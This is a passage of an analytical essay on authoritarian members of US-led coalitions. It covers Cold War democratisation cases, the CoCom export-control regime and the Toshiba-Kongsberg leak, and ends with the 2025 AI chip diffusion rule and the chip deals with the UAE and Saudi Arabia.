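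Kirkpatrick's premise that communist states do not become democracies held for ten years. Kagan writes in *The strongmen strike back* that communism proved "neither unreformable nor irreversible". Poland, Hungary and Czechoslovakia became democracies soon after 1989. In Nicaragua, one of Kirkpatrick's two examples, the revolutionaries who replaced Somoza lost an election in 1990 and handed over power, though their leader returned to office in 2007 and later dismantled the country's democracy. A defender can fairly reply that Soviet force had kept the East European regimes in place, and that the communist parties that won power on their own in China, Vietnam and Cuba still rule, but this is a much narrower claim than the original.

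The refugee count was selective even in 1979, since it left out the roughly ten million people whom Pakistan's military government, an American ally, had driven into India in 1971. Kirkpatrick's forecasts were more accurate. She was right about Taiwan, South Korea, Brazil, Argentina and Chile, but wrong to see promise in Zaire, where Mobutu Sese Seko, another American partner, stayed in power until rebels overthrew him in 1997. Iran fits her premise about worse successors. Persuasion's *Dictatorships and Double Standards Redux* revives her essay as a guide to building broader coalitions against Russia and China.

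### Gwangju and June 1987

South Korea is the closest thing to a test of outside pressure in a crisis, because the same general faced mass protests twice and the United States responded differently each time.

Park Chung-hee's intelligence chief shot him dead in October 1979. General Chun Doo-hwan took control of the army that December, and on 17 May 1980 he extended martial law to the whole country. The next day paratroopers in the southern city of Gwangju began beating and bayoneting demonstrators, and later opened fire. Residents seized weapons and drove the troops out, but the army retook the city on 27 May. The official death toll is around 200, but many Koreans believe the true number is much higher.

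The paratroopers were not under American operational control, but many other Korean units were, and the American commander agreed to the use of one regular division to restore order. At the White House on 22 May, officials decided that restoring order should come before pressing for political reform. *Democracy, Development, and the International System* (Boix 2011), drawing on a study by James Fowler, attributes the American preference for the status quo to fear of another Iran. In February 1981 Chun became the first foreign head of state to visit President Reagan. He had just commuted the death sentence of Kim Dae-jung, an opposition leader, as part of the understanding that led to the invitation. Washington's influence saved Kim's life, but the visit publicly endorsed the general who had condemned him. Many South Koreans concluded that the United States had approved of the killings.

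*Engaging Autocratic Allies to Promote Democracy* (Adesnik and McFaul, 2006) describes what had changed by 1987. In 1985 almost two thirds of voters had chosen opposition parties in an election for a powerless legislature, which embarrassed Chun. The previous American ambassador had avoided the opposition leaders, but his successor, James Lilley, made it known that they were friends of the embassy. In June 1987 Chun named another general, Roh Tae-woo, as his successor, and riots broke out across the country. Chun was considering sending in the army, but held back after Lilley brought him a personal letter from Reagan urging restraint. After 18 days of unrest Roh accepted direct elections, and he won that December because two opposition leaders split the vote.

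The letter probably helped, but Chun had other reasons for caution. Younger officers did not want to fire on crowds, and Seoul might have lost the 1988 Olympics after a massacre. Middle-class people had joined the students in the streets, and the memory of Gwangju made another massacre riskier for anyone who ordered it. The comparison therefore suggests that an American warning can sway a decision when the ruler and his army already have doubts. It doesn't show that the same warning would have worked in May 1980, when Chun was still seizing power and his troops had already begun killing people.

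### What made pressure succeed

Adesnik and McFaul compare South Korea with the Philippines and Chile, two other allies whose dictators gave way in the late 1980s. The Philippines is the hardest case for Kirkpatrick's argument, because Ferdinand Marcos was fighting a growing communist insurgency when Washington pressed him to reform. Paul Wolfowitz, then the State Department official responsible for East Asia, argued that keeping the American bases depended on good relations with Filipinos rather than with a government they despised. In 1984 the opposition won about a third of the seats in parliament, partly because more than 100,000 volunteers watched the polls. Marcos called an early presidential election for 1986 and claimed victory through massive fraud. As millions protested and his defence minister deserted him, a senator close to Reagan telephoned Marcos and told him he had to go.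 An American aircraft took him to Hawaii, and the insurgency then weakened.

In Chile, General Augusto Pinochet held a plebiscite in 1988 on whether he should rule for another eight years. American officials pressed the divided opposition to unite and paid to train election monitors. Pinochet lost by 54.5 per cent to 43 per cent.

Adesnik and McFaul draw several lessons from these cases. American officials sent their message well before the final crisis, and pressure worked best when the president and his subordinates said the same thing. When Reagan suggested that both sides might have cheated in the Philippine election, Marcos took it as a sign that he could stay in power. The Americans accepted small reforms, such as elections to weak parliaments, which let the opposition show its strength. They also met opposition leaders openly and made clear that a democratic government could expect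 aid. Even so, Adesnik and McFaul regard local democratic movements as the main cause of all three transitions, and think that diplomats only helped.

Park and Chiang refused to put their rule at risk in the 1970s, but Marcos, Pinochet and Roh each allowed a vote that he either expected to win or could survive losing. Marcos and Pinochet overestimated their popularity, while Roh correctly bet that the opposition would be divided. Marcos had a refuge in Hawaii, and Pinochet stayed on as commander of the army. Promising a dictator a safe retirement is unjust to his victims, but unlike a threat to cut aid, it reduces what he stands to lose by giving up power.

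Adesnik and McFaul's evidence is limited because they chose three successes, and they acknowledge that Reagan pressed some friendly dictatorships much harder than others. Duck of Minerva's *Democracy's empire* (2006) adds that all three countries belonged to an American informal empire, where Washington had unusual influence. Adesnik and McFaul's claim that democracy preserved access to the Philippine bases was also true only for a time. In 1991 the Philippine Senate, which Marcos had abolished and the new constitution had restored, rejected a new bases treaty by one vote. American forces left the following year, a loss the United States could bear because the Cold War was over.

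### Growth under American protection

Inclusion may also have helped democracy more slowly, by protecting countries while they grew richer. Growth tends to produce an educated workforce and a larger middle class. It can also make the wealthy less afraid of elections, because more of their wealth is in factories and savings, which are harder for a new government to seize than land.

Boix tested the link between income and democracy with data on sovereign states from 1820 to 2000. He compared each country with itself over time and allowed for shocks that hit all countries at once. He estimates that doubling income per head eventually adds about 0.2 points on a 0-to-1 democracy scale, though his coefficients imply something closer to 0.14 if he used natural logarithms. Income seems to cause democracy rather than the reverse, since past income predicted later democracy but past democracy did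 not predict later income.

Boix finds that the link between income and democracy was about 40 per cent weaker from 1933 to 1990, when great powers formed rival ideological camps, than in periods when the leading powers were all democracies. Between the world wars, about three quarters of countries with incomes above $3,000 a head (in 1996 dollars) were democracies. During the Cold War fewer than half were, and the share rose to about 60 per cent soon after the Soviet Union fell. Soviet control of Eastern Europe explains part of the gap. But Boix also argues that the United States backed dictators in poor countries where it feared revolution, which suggests that the American-led bloc protected growth but sometimes delayed the democracy that growth tends to bring.

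Taiwan fits the growth explanation well. Its economy had grown quickly for decades, and according to Adesnik and McFaul, Reagan never officially criticized its government. Congress was less patient, especially after gangsters working for Taiwanese military intelligence murdered Henry Liu, a writer critical of Chiang, at his home in California in 1984. Two years later, Chiang did not stop opposition politicians from founding a party in defiance of martial law.

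The timing suggests that weaker ties with the United States also encouraged reform. Taiwan had lost American recognition and its defence treaty in 1979, so it depended on goodwill in Congress, and it could ask for help more convincingly if it was freer. Chiang's motives are hard to establish, but this weakening of ties may have done more to encourage reform than the treaty had.

Iran shows that economic growth alone does not make a country democratic. In the mid-1970s it was richer per head than South Korea, and it had had American backing since before the generals took power in South Korea. Its wealth came largely from oil, and the Shah's government collected the revenue directly, without having to bargain with taxpayers or exporters. Boix finds that heavy dependence on oil exports makes a transition to democracy less likely, whatever a country's income.

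### Portugal after the coup

The Portuguese army overthrew the country's dictatorship in April 1974, which surprised the regime's American allies. The historian Irene Flunser Pimentel writes in Revista IDEES that after a failed mutiny that March, the CIA expected no further attempt for some months. Its analysts had begun a study called "Cracks in the Façade" but had not finished it when the regime collapsed.

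Communists joined the new provisional government, and Kissinger soon gave up hope for Portugal. In Washington that October, he compared Mário Soares, the Socialist leader and foreign minister, to Alexander Kerensky, whom the Bolsheviks had overthrown in 1917. Soares said he did not want to be a Kerensky. Kissinger replied, "Neither did Kerensky." He came to think that a communist Portugal might act as a vaccine by frightening the rest of Western Europe away from its own communist parties. Portugal also withdrew from NATO's nuclear planning group at American urging.

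Frank Carlucci, who became ambassador in early 1975, disagreed. He argued that Portugal had a conservative population, a strong Church and many moderate officers, and that isolating the country would only help the communists. The results of the April 1975 election for a constituent assembly supported his argument, since the Socialists won 38 per cent of the vote and the Communists less than 13. By July, Kissinger too wanted to offer the moderates economic aid. In November moderate officers put down a revolt by left-wing troops, and in 1976 Soares became prime minister after free parliamentary elections.

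West European parties and governments also helped. The West German Social Democrats had supported Soares since before the coup, and in July 1975 the leaders of the European Community, the forerunner of the European Union, announced that they would help only a pluralist democracy. The Portuguese brought about democracy mostly by themselves, but outside support gave the moderates money, contacts and credible prospects.

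NATO membership made a smaller contribution. It gave Washington a reason to stay engaged, and in April 1975 Portugal's revolutionary leaders decided to avoid anything that might push the country out of the alliance. But the policy Kissinger had first preferred would have wasted this advantage. Portugal's case supports Michael McFaul's argument, in a 2025 book, that Washington exaggerated communism's appeal throughout the Cold War.

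### The reward of joining Europe

Unlike NATO, the European Community made democracy a condition of entry and enforced it. It froze much of its association agreement with Greece after the 1967 coup. Franco's government asked for an association in 1962 and got only a trade agreement eight years later. Neither decision brought down a dictator. The Greek colonels fell because of the Cyprus crisis, and Franco died of natural causes in November 1975.

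The prospect of joining the European Community mattered more after the dictatorships fell than before. Konstantinos Karamanlis applied for Greece in 1975, less than a year after the junta fell, and Spain applied in July 1977, within weeks of its first free election. Membership offered access to markets and subsidies, and it reassured conservatives that an elected left-wing government would have to respect property and trade rules. Greece joined in 1981, and Spain and Portugal followed in 1986.

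Spanish civil guards seized parliament at gunpoint in February 1981, despite the country's membership talks. The coup failed within a day, mainly because King Juan Carlos ordered the army to stay loyal. The American secretary of state, Alexander Haig, called it an internal Spanish matter. Spain joined NATO the next year, and some supporters hoped that membership would keep restless officers busy outside politics. There was little ground for that hope, since armies had seized power in Greece and Turkey while both countries were NATO members.

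Turkey's experience shows that an offer of membership encourages reform much more when it is credible. After the European Union accepted Turkey as a candidate in 1999, the Turkish parliament abolished the death penalty and reduced the army's political role. Reform slowed after membership talks opened in 2005 and it became clear that several member governments did not want Turkey to join.

Southern Europe's transitions are hard to count as evidence for including dictatorships, because the European Community influenced these countries by keeping them out until they became democracies. An organisation that has already admitted a dictatorship can no longer offer membership as a reward for change.

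### Alliances, armies and the selection problem

Boix also compared countries formally allied with a great power to countries that were not. Outside the Cold War, an American alliance was associated with a gain of about 0.19 points in his measure of moves towards democracy. During the Cold War the gain was about 0.09, although the difference between the two periods could be due to chance. A Soviet alliance was associated with a loss of 0.15 points. Democracies allied with the United States were also more likely than other democracies to stay democratic, except during the Cold War, when that advantage disappeared and may have slightly reversed.

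Adam Casey's *The Durability of Client Regimes* (2020) examined all client autocracies from 1946 to 2010. It found that backing from the United States, Britain or France was not associated with longer regime survival, while Soviet backing was. His later book covers 280 Cold War autocracies, according to Hachette Speakers Bureau.

Casey explains the difference in the interview *Adam Casey on How Military Aid Can Stabilize and Destabilize Foreign Autocrats* (Democracy Paradox, 2024). The Soviet Union taught its clients to put the army under the ruling party's control, and the military never overthrew one of them. American advisers built professional, independent armies modeled on their own, and these were strong enough to remove the rulers they were supposed to protect. This weakens the common charge that American aid propped up dictators everywhere. But a coup usually replaces one autocrat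 with another, so shortening a dictator's rule does not necessarily bring democracy sooner.

Casey's explanation may also account for Cold War allies' poor record of keeping democracy. An army that can overthrow a dictator can also overthrow an elected government, as the South Korean, Greek and Turkish armies did. *A Push Toward Autocracy?* (2025) examined American security cooperation in Africa from 2005 to 2020 and found either no significant relationship with democracy or a weakly negative one. Military assistance appeared to harm civil liberties and government accountability in particular.

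The countries with American ties already differed from other dictatorships, and none of these studies fully corrects for this selection bias. Spain, Portugal and Greece sent workers to Western Europe and received millions of its tourists. South Korea and Taiwan relied on American universities and customers. All five were richer than most dictatorships by the time they democratised, and they might have done so without any alliance. Boix's theory implies a further bias. He expects a democratic power to support democracy mainly where incomes are high enough for it to last. If he is right, American pressure looks effective partly because Washington applied it where it was likely to work.

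Adjusting for wealth does not solve the problem. American protection helped make South Korea and Taiwan rich, so the adjustment would remove part of the benefit that defenders of inclusion want to measure. The result also depends on which countries are counted. Saudi Arabia and Egypt have worked closely with the United States for decades and are still authoritarian, so counting them would make inclusion look much less helpful.

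Portugal and Spain are again the fairest comparison. Portugal, a NATO member, came close to civil war after its dictatorship fell, whereas Spain, which had stayed outside NATO, held free elections 19 months after Franco's death. Portugal's wars in Africa explain much of the difference, but nothing in either country's history suggests that NATO membership brought democracy sooner.

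## Authoritarian members of the Cold War's technology coalition: CoCom

The Western bloc used CoCom, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, to agree on what technology to keep from communist states. Portugal joined in 1952, under Salazar, but Spain joined only at the end of 1985, ten years after Franco's death.

A technology embargo works only if every country that could supply an item refuses to, so one careless or dishonest member can cancel out the restraint of all the others. A coalition that needs bases may need only one willing host. Portugal, for example, was enough for the airlift to Israel in October 1973. In a technology coalition, the main worry about authoritarian members is therefore that controlled goods or know-how will reach the adversary through them.

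### A gentlemen's agreement

CoCom began work in Paris on 1 January 1950. It had no treaty, and in *Multilateral Export Control Policy*, the US Office of Technology Assessment (1979) doubts that the founders ever put their understanding in writing. Members promised to follow licensing rules they had all approved. West German officials told the Office that a formal organisation would probably collapse, because governments would have to defend the embargo in their parliaments and the French would refuse to acknowledge it publicly.

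The committee kept three lists of controlled goods. One covered munitions and another covered nuclear materials and equipment. Members seldom argued about either. The third covered industrial goods with possible military uses, such as computers and jet engines. Members agreed not to sell some of these industrial goods to communist countries at all and to sell others only in limited quantities. They could sell the rest if they monitored how the buyer used them and reported the sale.

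A company that wanted to sell an embargoed item applied to its own government, which could ask CoCom for an exception. Delegates considered the requests every week, and any member could block one, though members rarely did. In 1977 they considered 1,087 requests and rejected 31, and the United States objected to 30 of those. The United States also submitted about half of all requests in the 1970s, because American companies led the world in computers and often had buyers for them in communist countries.

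Each member government enforced CoCom's rules through its own laws, customs officers and courts, and CoCom had no penalties for a government that ignored the rules. *The Toshiba-Kongsberg Incident* (Wrubel, 1989) reports that CoCom had a permanent staff of about a dozen people and an annual budget of roughly $500,000.

At first, American aid kept CoCom together. In 1949 the United States gave Western Europe nearly $6.3 billion in aid, while Western Europe's total trade with Eastern Europe was about $1.8 billion. Under the Battle Act of 1951, a country that shipped embargoed goods could lose its aid, but no president ever imposed this penalty. By the late 1970s the United States no longer had this leverage, but the members stayed because they agreed on keeping military technology from the Soviet Union. *Economic Containment*, Mastanduno's standard history of CoCom, examines how they managed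 to cooperate for four decades.

### Whether members asked about the regime

The United States, Britain, France, Italy, Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg founded CoCom. Norway, Denmark, Canada and West Germany joined in early 1950, Portugal in 1952, and Japan, Greece and Turkey in 1953. As in NATO, Portugal was the only member that was a dictatorship when it joined, and Greece and Turkey kept their seats when military officers later took power. For a time in the early 1970s, three of the fifteen members were under authoritarian rule.

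Formally, every member had to license listed goods, vote on exceptions and prevent the re-export of other members' goods to communist countries. The last duty probably mattered most for Portugal, Greece and Turkey, which made little advanced technology.

The founding negotiations were secret, so there may have been objections to Salazar that never became public. The Office of Technology Assessment attributes countries' decisions to stay out to their neutrality, not their form of government. Sweden, Switzerland, Austria and Finland were democracies that did not want to compromise their neutral status. *Finding Common Ground* (1991), a National Academies report, lists the factors American law required the president to consider when deciding which countries to restrict. The named factors included whether a country was communist, its relations with the United States and its record on nuclear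 weapons, but not whether it was a democracy.

In the 1980s a CoCom subcommittee sorted some 20 non-members by whether they shared CoCom's aims and how well they controlled their exports. According to the National Academies' *An Assessment of the Multilateral Export Control System*, the subcommittee grouped South Korea with South Africa, as countries that shared the aims but lacked adequate controls. It put India, a democracy, with Singapore and Malaysia, as countries that did not share the aims and had few or no controls.

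CoCom's members considered democracy only when the organisation was losing its purpose. After the Soviet Union broke up, they set up a forum with reforming countries and offered to relax controls on exports to them. A Foreign Office paper described in NonPro Archive's *Page 156 from FCO 177-654* (2023) shows that Britain wanted to link the later relaxations to progress on export controls, arms control and democratisation.

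### The Portuguese gap at Macao

The clearest example of a dictatorship resisting the embargo comes from Macao, a small Portuguese territory on the coast of southern China. In August 1951, while Chinese and American troops were fighting in Korea, a State Department official was looking for ways to stop smuggling from Macao into China (Hope 1951, *Efforts to Prevent Smuggling from Macao to Communist China*). After Portuguese and Chinese soldiers exchanged fire at the border in July 1952, Portugal's ambassador suggested that letting "some" strategic goods through might calm the situation.

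The State Department doubted that shipments would affect China's attitude, since earlier ones had not appeared to, and wanted Portugal to bring the matter before CoCom (Bruce, 1952, *The Acting Secretary of State to the Embassy in Portugal*). Washington had already proposed applying CoCom's China list to Macao, with exceptions for goods the territory needed. The plan would have shifted blame for any shortages to the exporting countries in Europe. Salazar's government rejected it that September.

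The gap in Macao outlasted Portugal's dictatorship, so dictatorship does not explain it very well. When a National Academies panel visited in 1990, Portugal had been a democracy for well over a decade, but Macao still had no export controls. *Panel Foreign Fact-Finding Mission Reports* (National Academies, 1991) adds that many of Hong Kong's prosecutions for illegal exports concerned computers shipped to Macao. Portugal still could not defend Macao, which depended on China for food, so any government in Lisbon had reason to avoid a quarrel with China.

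### Easier licences in return for controls

By the 1980s the bigger gaps in export controls were outside CoCom. South Korea was mass-producing memory chips advanced enough to be controlled. Singapore made less but shipped a great deal. A panel that visited in 1986 concluded that smugglers could send controlled goods through its port "with virtual impunity", as they could to a lesser extent through Hong Kong (National Academies, *Panel Foreign Fact-Finding Mission Reports*). The American customs official responsible for Singapore was based in Bangkok and covered three countries.

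CoCom asked such countries to do five things:

1. issue certificates confirming imports and deliveries;
2. control the re-export of listed goods that came from CoCom members;
3. control exports of listed goods they made themselves;
4. cooperate with checks on buyers before and after shipment;
5. help with enforcement, including in free-trade zones.

In return, section 5(k) of the American export law offered them the easier licensing that CoCom members had. Washington granted these benefits in stages, as each country improved its controls. Singapore, where one party had governed since 1959 and kept the opposition weak, received its first two benefits in October 1987. South Korea signed an agreement that year, but its parliament did not ratify it until 1989, and its first benefits were due in late 1990. In early 1990 Taiwan had neither an agreement nor a control list, though officials told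 the visiting panel they were ready to negotiate. Switzerland and Finland, both neutral democracies, had by then received almost all the benefits.

Singapore's government could sign an agreement with little opposition from its parliament, but signing did not guarantee enforcement. In South Korea and Taiwan, the panel found detailed plans but little evidence that officials were carrying them out. The incentives to cooperate also came mostly from the United States. Other CoCom members rarely restricted sales of controlled goods to non-communist countries, except for weapons and items related to proliferation, so a country that refused to cooperate could often buy from them instead.

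The 5(k) agreements offered better access to technology but no say over the rules, and South Korean officials told the panel they would rather join CoCom outright. As a member, South Korea could lobby all the other members to restrict exports to North Korea and argue directly for removing its own products from the list. Membership would also bring international recognition.

### What Toshiba and Kongsberg sold

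The most notorious leak came from two democracies, Japan and Norway. According to Wrubel, an American spy ring had warned the Soviet Union that the US Navy was tracking its submarines by the noise of their propellers. In 1980 Tekmashimport, a Soviet trade organisation linked to the KGB, sought machines that could make quieter propellers. It approached Wako Koeki, a small Japanese trading firm with an office in Moscow, which brought in Toshiba Machine, a subsidiary of the electronics group Toshiba. C. Itoh, one of Japan's largest trading houses, handled the export. Kongsberg, an arms manufacturer owned by the Norwegian state, supplied the computers that guided the machines and the software for designing and producing propellers.

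The 1981 deal covered four milling machines for $17.4 million. King's College London's *The Toshiba-Kongsberg case* (2014) describes them as two storeys high and able to shape propellers 30 feet across. Each could control movement along nine axes at once, which allowed it to cut complicated curves. CoCom banned sales of machines with more than two axes, so Toshiba Machine applied to Japan's trade ministry for a licence to export another model, the TDP 70/110, which it said had two axes and would go to an electricity utility in Leningrad. The model did not appear in the company's sales brochures, but no official questioned the application or noticed that a different machine left the country. Kongsberg told Norway's trade ministry that its equipment was for less sophisticated machinery.

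The licences described lawful products, so only someone who inspected the shipment or its destination could have caught the fraud. The machines went to a shipyard in Leningrad, where Soviet workers had installed two by December 1983. Toshiba Machine also sold the Soviet Union four five-axis machines, which it disguised as drilling machines, for $10.7 million.

The United States first raised the sales with Tokyo in 1986. *The Toshiba Case* (1990), a CIA officer's account, records that Japan denied them three times and opened an investigation only after American press reports in April 1987. Norway had begun a serious inquiry a little earlier. Its police found that from 1974 to 1984 a Kongsberg subsidiary had supplied 140 computerised milling devices that ended up in the Soviet Union. Most had gone to companies in other European countries, which attached them to their own equipment and re-exported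 them, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Foreign Sales of Technology to Soviets Told*.

### What the Soviet Navy gained

A Pentagon official estimated that the machines had saved the Soviet Union seven to ten years of work on propellers and that the United States would have to spend $25–30 billion to catch up. Senator Jesse Helms said that NATO could once hear Soviet submarines from 200 miles away but could now hear them from only ten. Other estimates of the cost ranged from $1 billion to $100 billion, so the figures are of little use.

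It is also unclear whether the machines caused the improvement. American officials gave conflicting accounts of whether Soviet propellers became quieter before or after the sale, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Toshiba Unit, 2 Executives Guilty in Export Case*. Any improvement before the end of 1983 must have had another cause. Some officials also had a motive to emphasise the damage. The CIA officer writes that many in the Defense Department used and leaked the agency's information to argue for more spending on submarines. The sale was clearly illegal and probably useful to the Soviet Navy, but nobody has shown that it was worth tens of billions of dollars.

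### The penalties

Japan barred Toshiba Machine from trading with communist countries for a year, at an estimated cost of more than $100 million. It stopped C. Itoh from exporting machine tools to the Soviet bloc for three months and sent Wako Koeki a letter of reprimand. Toshiba, the parent company of Toshiba Machine, said it had known nothing about the sale, but its chairman and its president both resigned.

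The criminal penalties were much lighter. Prosecutors could bring charges only over the parts and software that followed the machines, because a three-year time limit had expired for the machines themselves. In March 1988 a Tokyo court fined Toshiba Machine two million yen, about $15,700, and gave two executives suspended prison sentences. Norway closed Kongsberg's trading company and charged its manager with giving false information to the licensing authorities. Congress added sanctions on the companies that August. The Reagan administration had opposed mandatory sanctions, arguing that the problem was broader than two firms (Reagan Library text, September 1987).

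Both governments then tightened their controls. Japan's trade ministry increased its export-control staff from 43 to 106, and parliament raised the maximum prison sentence from three years to five.

### Regime type and the record of leaks

CoCom's record does not show that democracies leak more technology than authoritarian states, because CoCom never had authoritarian and democratic members with equally valuable technology to compare. The Soviet Union went to Japan and Norway because companies there made what it wanted. Turkey, the only member under authoritarian rule in 1981, had no comparable industry.

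Democracies may also look worse because their leaks are easier to discover. Norwegian police published their findings, and a Japanese court heard the Toshiba case in public. If a company close to Salazar had done something similar, the censors would probably have kept it out of the newspapers. The lack of a famous Portuguese, Greek or Turkish scandal is therefore weak evidence that these members obeyed the rules.

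Changes within a single country, such as France, are more informative. In 1976, CoCom refused to let an American company, Cyril Bath, sell metal-forming presses to the Soviet Union. Wrubel reports that French firms had already sold the Soviets comparable machines without asking CoCom. Other members named France as the most frequent violator in 1979, though French officials denied it and pointed to Britain. In 1981, French intelligence obtained Soviet lists of Western technology to acquire. The government gave a central security office responsibility for the problem, and by 1986 the National Academies panel thought French industry had probably become "overcareful".

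France tightened its controls without changing its form of government, and Japan did so after the Toshiba scandal under the same governing party. Portugal became a democracy but still left Macao as a gap in the controls. In these cases, what a government knew about Soviet purchasing and what it stood to lose by enforcing the rules explain its conduct better than regime type does.

Smugglers set up companies in Sweden, which had few laws against re-export, and moved goods through Austria, where customs officers were reluctant to seize shipments in transit. South Korea under Chun, by contrast, had tight internal security, no official Soviet presence and hardly any direct trade with the Soviet Union. The threat from North Korea also gave it a reason to be careful even before it had a proper control system.

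### The quarrel over Siberian gas

CoCom's worst political dispute was also among democracies. In December 1981, after Poland's communist government imposed martial law, Reagan barred American companies from supplying equipment for a pipeline that would carry Siberian gas to Western Europe. In June 1982 he extended the ban to their foreign subsidiaries and to European firms that used American technology under licence. Britain, France, West Germany and Italy rejected the extension and told or encouraged their companies to honour the contracts. The United States punished some of the companies, but Reagan lifted the ban that November and the pipeline went ahead.

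The allies disagreed about what the embargo was for. The Europeans accepted a strategic embargo, which withholds goods that would strengthen an opponent's armed forces. But Washington wanted to punish the Soviet government and reduce its income, and tried to add oil and gas equipment to CoCom's list. The Europeans also noticed that Washington was trying to restrict their equipment sales even though Reagan had resumed American grain sales to the Soviet Union in 1981.

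European Community officials later described the restrictions as a "rude jolt". Companies began looking for parts from outside the United States so that Washington could not block their exports. One British firm was using a computer to list all its American components and find other suppliers. CoCom survived the dispute, and its members met in 1983 and 1985 to strengthen the strategic controls, but American pressure had given Washington's closest partners a commercial reason to depend less on the United States.

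### How CoCom ended and what replaced it

CoCom lost its purpose when the Soviet bloc collapsed. In 1990 its members began replacing the industrial list with a much shorter one and agreed to treat Poland, Hungary and Czechoslovakia more leniently. Western governments soon wanted to help Russia modernise, which was hard to reconcile with an embargo against it. European governments were also less willing to let one country veto their exports. The members dissolved the committee on 31 March 1994.

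American conservatives wanted a successor to CoCom with real obligations. The Heritage Foundation's *Proliferation* proposed making any Russian participation conditional and expelling members that broke the guidelines or threatened another member. It also proposed a "no undercut" rule, barring any member from making a sale that another had refused.

The Wassenaar Arrangement, which began work in 1996, is much weaker than CoCom. *The Reincarnation of COCOM* (Lipson, 1999) calls it the first export control regime of the post-Cold War period. It covers conventional arms and goods with both civilian and military uses. Its members agree on common control lists, but each decides for itself what to license, and none can veto another's sale. A member that makes a sale another has refused may have to report it. The arrangement names no adversary and aims to prevent dangerous accumulations of weapons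 anywhere.

Russia had an elected president when it became a founding member of the Wassenaar Arrangement, CoCom's successor. By the time it invaded Ukraine in 2022, it was an authoritarian regime, and it could still block changes to the control lists because they require consensus. NATO had faced a similar problem with Greece after the 1967 coup, but Greece's military rulers had no reason to help the alliance's main adversary. In a technology coalition, a member that changes sides can use its vote to keep the controls out of date.

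### Proposals for chips and AI

Recent writers have returned to CoCom because the United States is again restricting a rival's access to technology. Gray, in *Cold War Lessons for a Constrained America*, describes a return to economic containment, this time of China. The Jamestown Foundation's *Can Export Controls Win a New Cold War* notes that the Cold War embargo was easier to enforce because the Soviet Union and China largely cut themselves off from Western trade, whereas China is now one of the largest trading partners of almost every country that might join a new committee.

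Proposals from 2025 and 2026 disagree about whom to include in an AI coalition. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for controls agreed among groups of countries, so that Washington would not have to rely on treaty bodies alone. It refers to allies and partners but does not require them to be democracies. Amodei's proposed coalition of democracies would have a stricter membership rule than CoCom did. Phillips-Robins and colleagues favour a looser network that would still deal with the Gulf monarchies.

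CoCom's history suggests separating access to technology from a vote on the rules. Salazar's Portugal received both in 1952. In 1987 Singapore received easier licences but no vote, and had to control re-exports in return. For an authoritarian state that buys advanced chips but does not make them, Singapore's terms cover the main risk, that the chips will be re-exported. The United States can also withdraw such terms alone, whereas removing a member from a body that works by consensus may require that member's agreement.

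## Authoritarian partners in US-led AI coalitions, 2025 and 2026

In January 2025, a week before President Joe Biden left office, his administration issued the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, which set terms for exporting advanced AI chips to every country. Most people called it the diffusion rule.

The rule put countries into three tiers. The first tier included the United States and 18 close partners, among them Britain, Japan and Taiwan, and their companies could buy chips almost freely. The third tier included countries under American arms embargoes, such as China, Russia and Iran, which could buy almost none. Every other country was in the middle tier and had a quota through 2027 equivalent to roughly 50,000 of Nvidia's H100, the leading chip of 2023. A government could double its quota by signing a security agreement with Washington, and companies that met security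 standards could get larger allowances. An approved American cloud company could build abroad if it kept at least half its AI computing power at home and put no more than 7 per cent in any one middle-tier country. The rule also restricted exports of the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, of the most powerful closed models.

The tiers did not follow regime type. The United Arab Emirates (UAE), Saudi Arabia and Qatar were in the second tier with India, Israel and Poland. Of the seven countries in the Cold War argument, South Korea, Taiwan and Spain were in the first tier, Portugal, Greece and Turkey in the second, and Iran in the third. Portugal, a NATO member for 75 years and a democracy for nearly 50, had the same quota as Saudi Arabia, an absolute monarchy.

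On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply with the AI Diffusion Rule, President Donald Trump's Commerce Department announced that it was withdrawing the rule. The department said the rule would have burdened American companies and damaged relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-class status. Selling advanced chips to the Gulf still required a licence under older controls, but without the rule's quotas, the amount each country could buy became a matter for negotiation.

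### The chip deals with the UAE and Saudi Arabia

Trump was in Riyadh on the day the Commerce Department withdrew the rule. Nvidia announced there that it would sell 18,000 of its newest chips, the GB300, to Humain, a new AI company owned by the Saudi state investment fund, and several hundred thousand more over five years. Two days later, in Abu Dhabi, Trump and the Emirati president announced plans for a data-centre campus that would eventually draw 5 gigawatts, about as much as five large nuclear reactors produce. The campus is being built by G42, an Emirati company chaired by the president's brother, who is also the national security adviser. The first gigawatt, called Stargate UAE, is for OpenAI and its partners. Under a preliminary agreement reported at the time, the UAE could import up to 500,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year, with a fifth going to G42 and the rest to American companies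 operating in the country.

In return, the UAE promised to align its national security rules with American ones, prevent the diversion of chips, and finance data centres in the United States at least as large as those it was getting at home. G42 had sold its holdings in Chinese companies and agreed to remove equipment made by Huawei, the Chinese telecoms and chip company, before Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in it in 2024. Humain's chief executive likewise promised not to buy from Huawei. These commitments covered only particular companies, and Emirati and Saudi phone networks went on using Huawei equipment. The UAE had refused Washington's demand to remove Huawei from its networks, and partly for that reason it suspended talks on buying F-35 fighters in 2021.

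American law keeps the details of individual export licences confidential, so the public figures come from what companies and officials choose to announce. They measure different things:

| Buyer | Number of chips | What the figure describes |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, in the UAE | Equivalent of 21,500 A100s (a 2020 Nvidia chip) | In place by late 2025, under licences from the Biden years |
| Microsoft, in the UAE | Equivalent of 60,400 more A100s | Licensed in September 2025 |
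| G42 | Equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s | Licensed in November 2025 |
| Humain | Equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s | Licensed in November 2025 |
| All buyers in the UAE | Up to 500,000 a year | Reported plan, May 2025 |
| Humain | Up to 600,000 | Planned maximum, November 2025 |

Only the first row describes chips that had arrived. Microsoft used its September licences for GB300s, each of which has the computing power of several A100s, so the number of physical chips was much smaller than 60,400. A licence permits a sale but does not show that one took place, and the US government publishes no running total of deliveries, so the number of chips G42 and Humain had received by late 2026 is not publicly established. The largest figures cited are for planned deliveries. For example, CSIS's *What the Iran War Is Costing Joint Gulf-U.S. Ambitions for AI* describes Nvidia as "supplying up to 600,000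 GPUs" through its partnership with Humain.

The licensed amounts were modest. According to Phillips-Robins and colleagues, OpenAI's data centre in Abilene was running about 100,000 chips of the previous model on a little over 200 megawatts by the end of 2025. At that rate, 35,000 chips would need a little over 70 megawatts, less than 2 per cent of what the Abu Dhabi campus is meant to draw. Washington had approved the first instalment of a very large plan and could refuse the next. Nixon kept no such check in 1972, when he promised the Shah almost any weapon he wanted.

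### A "coalition of capabilities"

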